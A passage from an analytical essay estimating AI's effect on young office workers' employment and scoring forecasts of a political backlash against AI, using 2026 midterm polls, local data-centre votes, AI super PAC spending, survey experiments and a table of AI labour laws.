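| Severe | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.0 × 0.415 | −59% |

Judging by the recent trend, the middle case may be somewhat too pessimistic unless adoption speeds up. The gap for young workers grew from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months, and at that rate it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. If AI caused the whole gap, *a* × *d* would be 0.36, as in the middle case. If AI caused half, as the results that account for education might suggest, *a* × *d* would be 0.18, close to the mild case.

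Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen by about 3 percent a year since November 2022. A halving would require it to fall by about 14 percent a year from now on. If demand rose 10 percent, AI would have to take over about 55 percent of the work, for example if it could do 90 percent and was used for 60 percent of that. Employment could fall that fast if companies stopped hiring juniors altogether for a year or two. A 10 to 20 percent probability of a halving seems about right, which is far higher than the base rate for occupations would suggest.

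Amodei's unemployment figure is harder to reach. Suppose there are 10 million entry-level office jobs. In the middle case, 3 million of them disappear, which would add 1.8 points to the unemployment rate if nobody found other work. So far, growth in less exposed jobs has made up for about two-thirds of the decline among young workers. If that continues, the rate would rise by about 0.6 points. In the severe case, with no such growth, 5.9 million more unemployed people would raise the rate by 3.5 points, from about 4 percent to 7.5 percent. Unemployment would reach 10 percent by 2030 only if experienced workers also started losing their jobs in large numbers or a recession occurred at the same time.

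## What the record implies for forecasts of AI politics

AI could provoke a political backlash without raising unemployment, because people can fear for their jobs long before they lose them. Since 2025, several politicians, executives and writers have predicted such a backlash. Some meant hostile opinion or votes, while others meant protest or new laws. By late 2026, these forms of backlash had developed at very different speeds.

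### Forecasts with dates

In May 2025 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, told Axios that job losses from AI would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. The forecast has a date, but scoring it will require a definition of "major". *AI 2027*, the scenario of very fast AI progress, is easier to check. It describes 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026, and 20 percent of Americans calling AI the country's most important problem by October 2027.

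Other predictions depend on job losses happening first. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia warned in late 2025 that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25 percent within two or three years and bring unprecedented social disruption. In January 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said at Davos that replacing America's two million truck drivers all at once would cause civil unrest. Yang gave much the same warning in 2018, and it hasn't been tested either.

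Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned at the same meeting that the industry would lose the public's permission to use scarce energy unless AI brought clear benefits. This forecast came closest to describing what voters did that November, although it was about energy rather than jobs.

Two other groups expected AI to matter less to voters. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI might not divide voters as earlier economic shocks had. In April, senior congressional staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Only 6 percent included AI or data centers, while 93 percent included inflation, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

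| Forecast | Made | What it predicts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 10,000 protesters | April 2025 | Protest | Due by the end of 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: top problem for 20% | April 2025 | Importance to voters | Due in October 2027 |
| Bannon | May 2025 | Importance to voters | Due in November 2028 |
| Warner | Late 2025 | Unrest, if graduates cannot find work | Condition not met |
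| Dimon | January 2026 | Unrest, if truckers lose their jobs at once | Condition not met |
| Nadella | January 2026 | Hostile opinion, over energy | Largely right |
| Battiston and colleagues | March 2026 | Little polarization | Right so far about the parties |
| Congressional staffers | April 2026 | Little importance to voters | Right |

### Opinion

Forecasts of hostile public opinion were right. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and reached the conclusion in its title.

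This forecast was fairly easy to get right, because people were already pessimistic about AI and jobs. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and 66 percent of their control group expected AI to reduce jobs. Most people had not thought about the subject in much detail. Only 24 percent knew that chatbots work by prediction, and most overestimated how many robots their country had.

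Public hostility to automation has also been a poor predictor of legislation. Most Americans wanted limits on automation in 2017, but Congress passed none. Demand for regulation looks even stronger now. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI even if they slowed its development. But the question was about safety, and people who want safer AI may not want laws that protect jobs such as accounting.

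### How much AI mattered in November 2026

Polls from the midterm elections seem to disagree wildly about whether voters cared:

| What the poll measured | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What drove people's votes | Cygnal, after the election | AI 1%, the lowest of all options |
| Issues among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, October | AI 35%, economy 85% |
| Issues extremely important to their vote | Gallup, October | Data center construction 30%, Iran 47% |
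| Whether data centers were a major factor | CBS News exit polls | Yes for over half |

These results are compatible, since a voter could care about AI, and even count a data center as a major factor, but choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Answers depend so much on wording that a forecast of AI's "importance to voters" means little unless it specifies the poll question. The Cygnal figure comes from Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, a report on a Newsweek webinar where the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, described its results. The figure is consistent with a larger poll, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), in which about 40 percent of voters named the economy as the top issue and about 30 percent named the state of democracy, leaving about 30 percent for everything else.

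The congressional staffers were therefore right about AI, but they underestimated foreign policy. Only 23 percent of them had picked national security or foreign policy, while *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the Iran war was one of voters' three leading concerns. The *AI 2027* forecast of 20 percent looks much too high. Asking people to name the "most important problem" is slightly different from asking what drove their vote, but a rise from about 1 percent to 20 percent in eleven months would take a shock on the scale of a recession or a war.

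Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local votes. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Towns tend to hold such votes where a proposal has already started a fight, so these results probably exaggerate opposition elsewhere. But it is strong elsewhere too, since 72 percent of people in the Quinnipiac poll opposed a data center in their own community.

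It is less clear that this anger changed who won seats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits it with helping Democrats win control of Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) partly supports this, since most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed data centers and still voted Republican. High prices and an unpopular president also helped Democrats. Chow and the Cygnal pollster could both be right, because an issue that moves 1 percent of voters can decide a close race, as robots may have done in Michigan in 2016.

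Campaign money is even weaker evidence of what voters thought about AI. Political groups funded by the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One group, Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while another, Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In South Carolina, Leading the Future supported the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But in a New York primary, Public First spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and he also lost, to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

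White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency groups, and most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. These losses seem to reflect a good year for Democrats more than voters' views on AI.

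### Why data centers got the blame

Fear for jobs was part of the anger at data centers, but nobody has measured how large a part. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the webinar Mills describes, thought executives' public warnings about job losses had added to people's anxiety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who were frightened about the careers they were starting. But he said voters were angry more about a world moving too fast for them to control than about any one thing AI had done. People in focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

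Workers hurt by robots often turned against immigrants, who had not taken their jobs. Opponents of data centers are targeting the right industry, and their complaints about electricity bills and water are reasonable. But blocking a data center does almost nothing to protect the job of a clerk whose employer buys AI, because the software can run on computers in another state.

Data centers also make a good target because opponents seldom need a new law to stop one. A developer usually needs permission from local officials, who can refuse it. California's Teamsters and the dockworkers had a similar advantage, but an accountant has no similar way to stop a firm from installing new software.

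### Experiments on AI and political views

Telling people that AI will soon take jobs has little effect on what they want from government. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang (who had also run the earlier experiments on automation warnings) surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), those who read a forecast worried slightly more about unemployment, but their support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that people found that date more believable. If so, a warning can be less effective when it predicts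 job losses too soon.

Battiston and colleagues tested the effect of political speeches instead. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they showed 11,418 people an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement increased support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points. It had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic statement reduced it by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5.

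The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", therefore claims a little too much. The pessimistic speech is the kind an anti-AI campaign would use, and it did not put people off. A more useful result for forecasters is the gap between what people said and what they did:

11,418 × 43% ≈ 4,900 said they would sign a petition

11,418 × 3% ≈ 340 signed one

About half of those who signed a petition chose the balanced one, which asked politicians both to promote the technology and to protect workers. The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found that the speeches no longer affected their policy views.

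Part of this work is now out of date. Battiston and colleagues set out to explain why parties were ignoring AI, but by November 2026 candidates were insulting each other over data centers. Their experiment also could not test how people respond to a data center planned near their homes, which turned out to mobilize them far more than speeches did. Their other claim, that AI may not polarize voters, has held up. In July 2026, 51 percent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and Persily saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted to restrict data centers. AI could quickly become a partisan issue, however, if Democrats decide that it helped them win.

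Seeing AI do their own work may affect workers' political views more than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The workers became more supportive of regulating AI and taxing automation, but not of ordinary redistribution. If that result is typical, workers who feel threatened want the kind of law that legislators have been least willing to pass.

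In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that using AI had a different effect. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age British adults three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. Those encouraged to use it did not think their jobs were at greater risk. They liked AI more and were less keen on government limits on it, but they also moved to the left and became more supportive of social policy. Haslberger and colleagues think these participants expected AI to be good for themselves and bad for others.

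Opposition may not fade as more people use AI. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account when most people had never tried it. The 2023 version also needed a person to direct it at every step, and an office worker who watches an AI agent finish a whole day's work may be less reassured. Americans have remained negative about AI while using it much more.

### Laws about AI and jobs

Legislators have proposed many laws on AI and work, and the ones they have passed are narrow:

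| Proposal | What it does or would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices, 2025 | Ask employers whether automation contributed to a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, US Senate, 2025 | Make large employers report layoffs due to AI | Introduced in November 2025 |
| California "No Robo Bosses" bill, 2025 | Stop employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline people | Vetoed in October 2025 |
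| EU Platform Work Directive, 2024 | Require a human to make the decision to drop a delivery rider or driver from an app | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |
| New York law on state agencies, 2024 | Limits agencies' use of AI to displace their own staff | Signed |
| Illinois laws on therapy and teaching, 2025 | Ban therapy by AI and require human instructors at community colleges | Signed |
| Tax on automation, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, 2025 | Tax large firms that replace workers with machines | Not enacted |

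Like most anti-offshoring bills that passed, the New York law on state agencies covers only the state's own work. The Illinois laws protect therapists and teachers, but supporters could defend those laws on the grounds of patient safety and teaching quality. None of the American laws in the table stops a private company from replacing its accountants with software.

Reporting requirements are the easiest of these proposals to pass because they cost employers little, and the Senate bill had a sponsor from each party, Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley. But they may not reveal much. In the first months of New York's new form, no company said that automation had contributed to its layoffs. Employers have little reason to admit it, and a firm that has stopped hiring graduates has no layoffs to report. Mamo saw the same difficulty in November 2026. He said politicians might still try rules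 on AI-related layoffs but did not yet have a strong set of answers.

The industry has had trouble getting the laws it wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years, and Leading the Future is still campaigning for national rules that override state laws. Until it succeeds, opponents can try to pass restrictions in 50 state legislatures. But the industry doesn't need a new law to avoid limits on replacing workers, only enough allies to block a bill that would impose them. The poor results of its campaign spending do not show that it lacks those allies.

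### Reasons AI could be different

Voters know of OpenAI and its rivals, whereas few people in a car-making town could have named the company that built the robots. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills. Being grouped with those industries is a bad sign for AI companies, although health insurers have stayed in business despite decades of unpopularity.

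AI company leaders also predict job losses themselves. In 2016 politicians could blame factory closures on foreigners partly because hardly anyone was talking about robots, but a candidate in 2028 can quote Amodei's predictions. Voters are therefore more likely to blame AI for job losses, including some with other causes. Companies may encourage this mistake if they find it more flattering to attribute layoffs to AI than to admit poor sales.

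AI also threatens the jobs of educated office workers, who are more likely than factory workers to vote, write to legislators and know journalists. It may therefore be the first real test of Blinder's forecast of a backlash from professionals. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is an early example of such a backlash. After 148 days, the writers won limits on how studios could use AI, through a contract rather than a law. Most office workers have no union and could not win limits this way.

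There are two reasons to expect a weaker political reaction from educated workers. First, they are scattered across large cities, like the programmers who lost work to India. Second, the losses so far have come from employers not hiring people in their early twenties. People that age vote less than older people, and a graduate with 200 rejected applications seldom learns whether AI was the cause. If losses continue to come through reduced hiring, the political reaction will probably be general anger at the parties in power, as it was in places with many robots. Layoffs of experienced staff would be more dangerous for the AI industry.

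These differences justify a higher estimate than the record alone would, at least for attitudes and votes. Bannon's forecast has perhaps a 30 percent chance of coming true, if "major" means that at least 10 percent of voters in 2028 name AI or its effect on jobs as their most important issue. Candidates could easily bring up AI in many speeches and advertisements without that many voters naming it, as happened with outsourcing in 2004.

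The record deserves more weight in forecasts of laws, because hostile public opinion does not remove the points at which a bill can be blocked. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. There is around a 15 percent chance that by the end of 2028 Congress will require companies to report AI-related layoffs, and about a 2 percent chance that it will restrict private employers in general from replacing workers with AI. At least one more state will almost certainly pass a narrow law that protects a particular occupation or the state's own employees. More towns will also refuse data centers, which could raise the cost of AI somewhat but will not save many office jobs.
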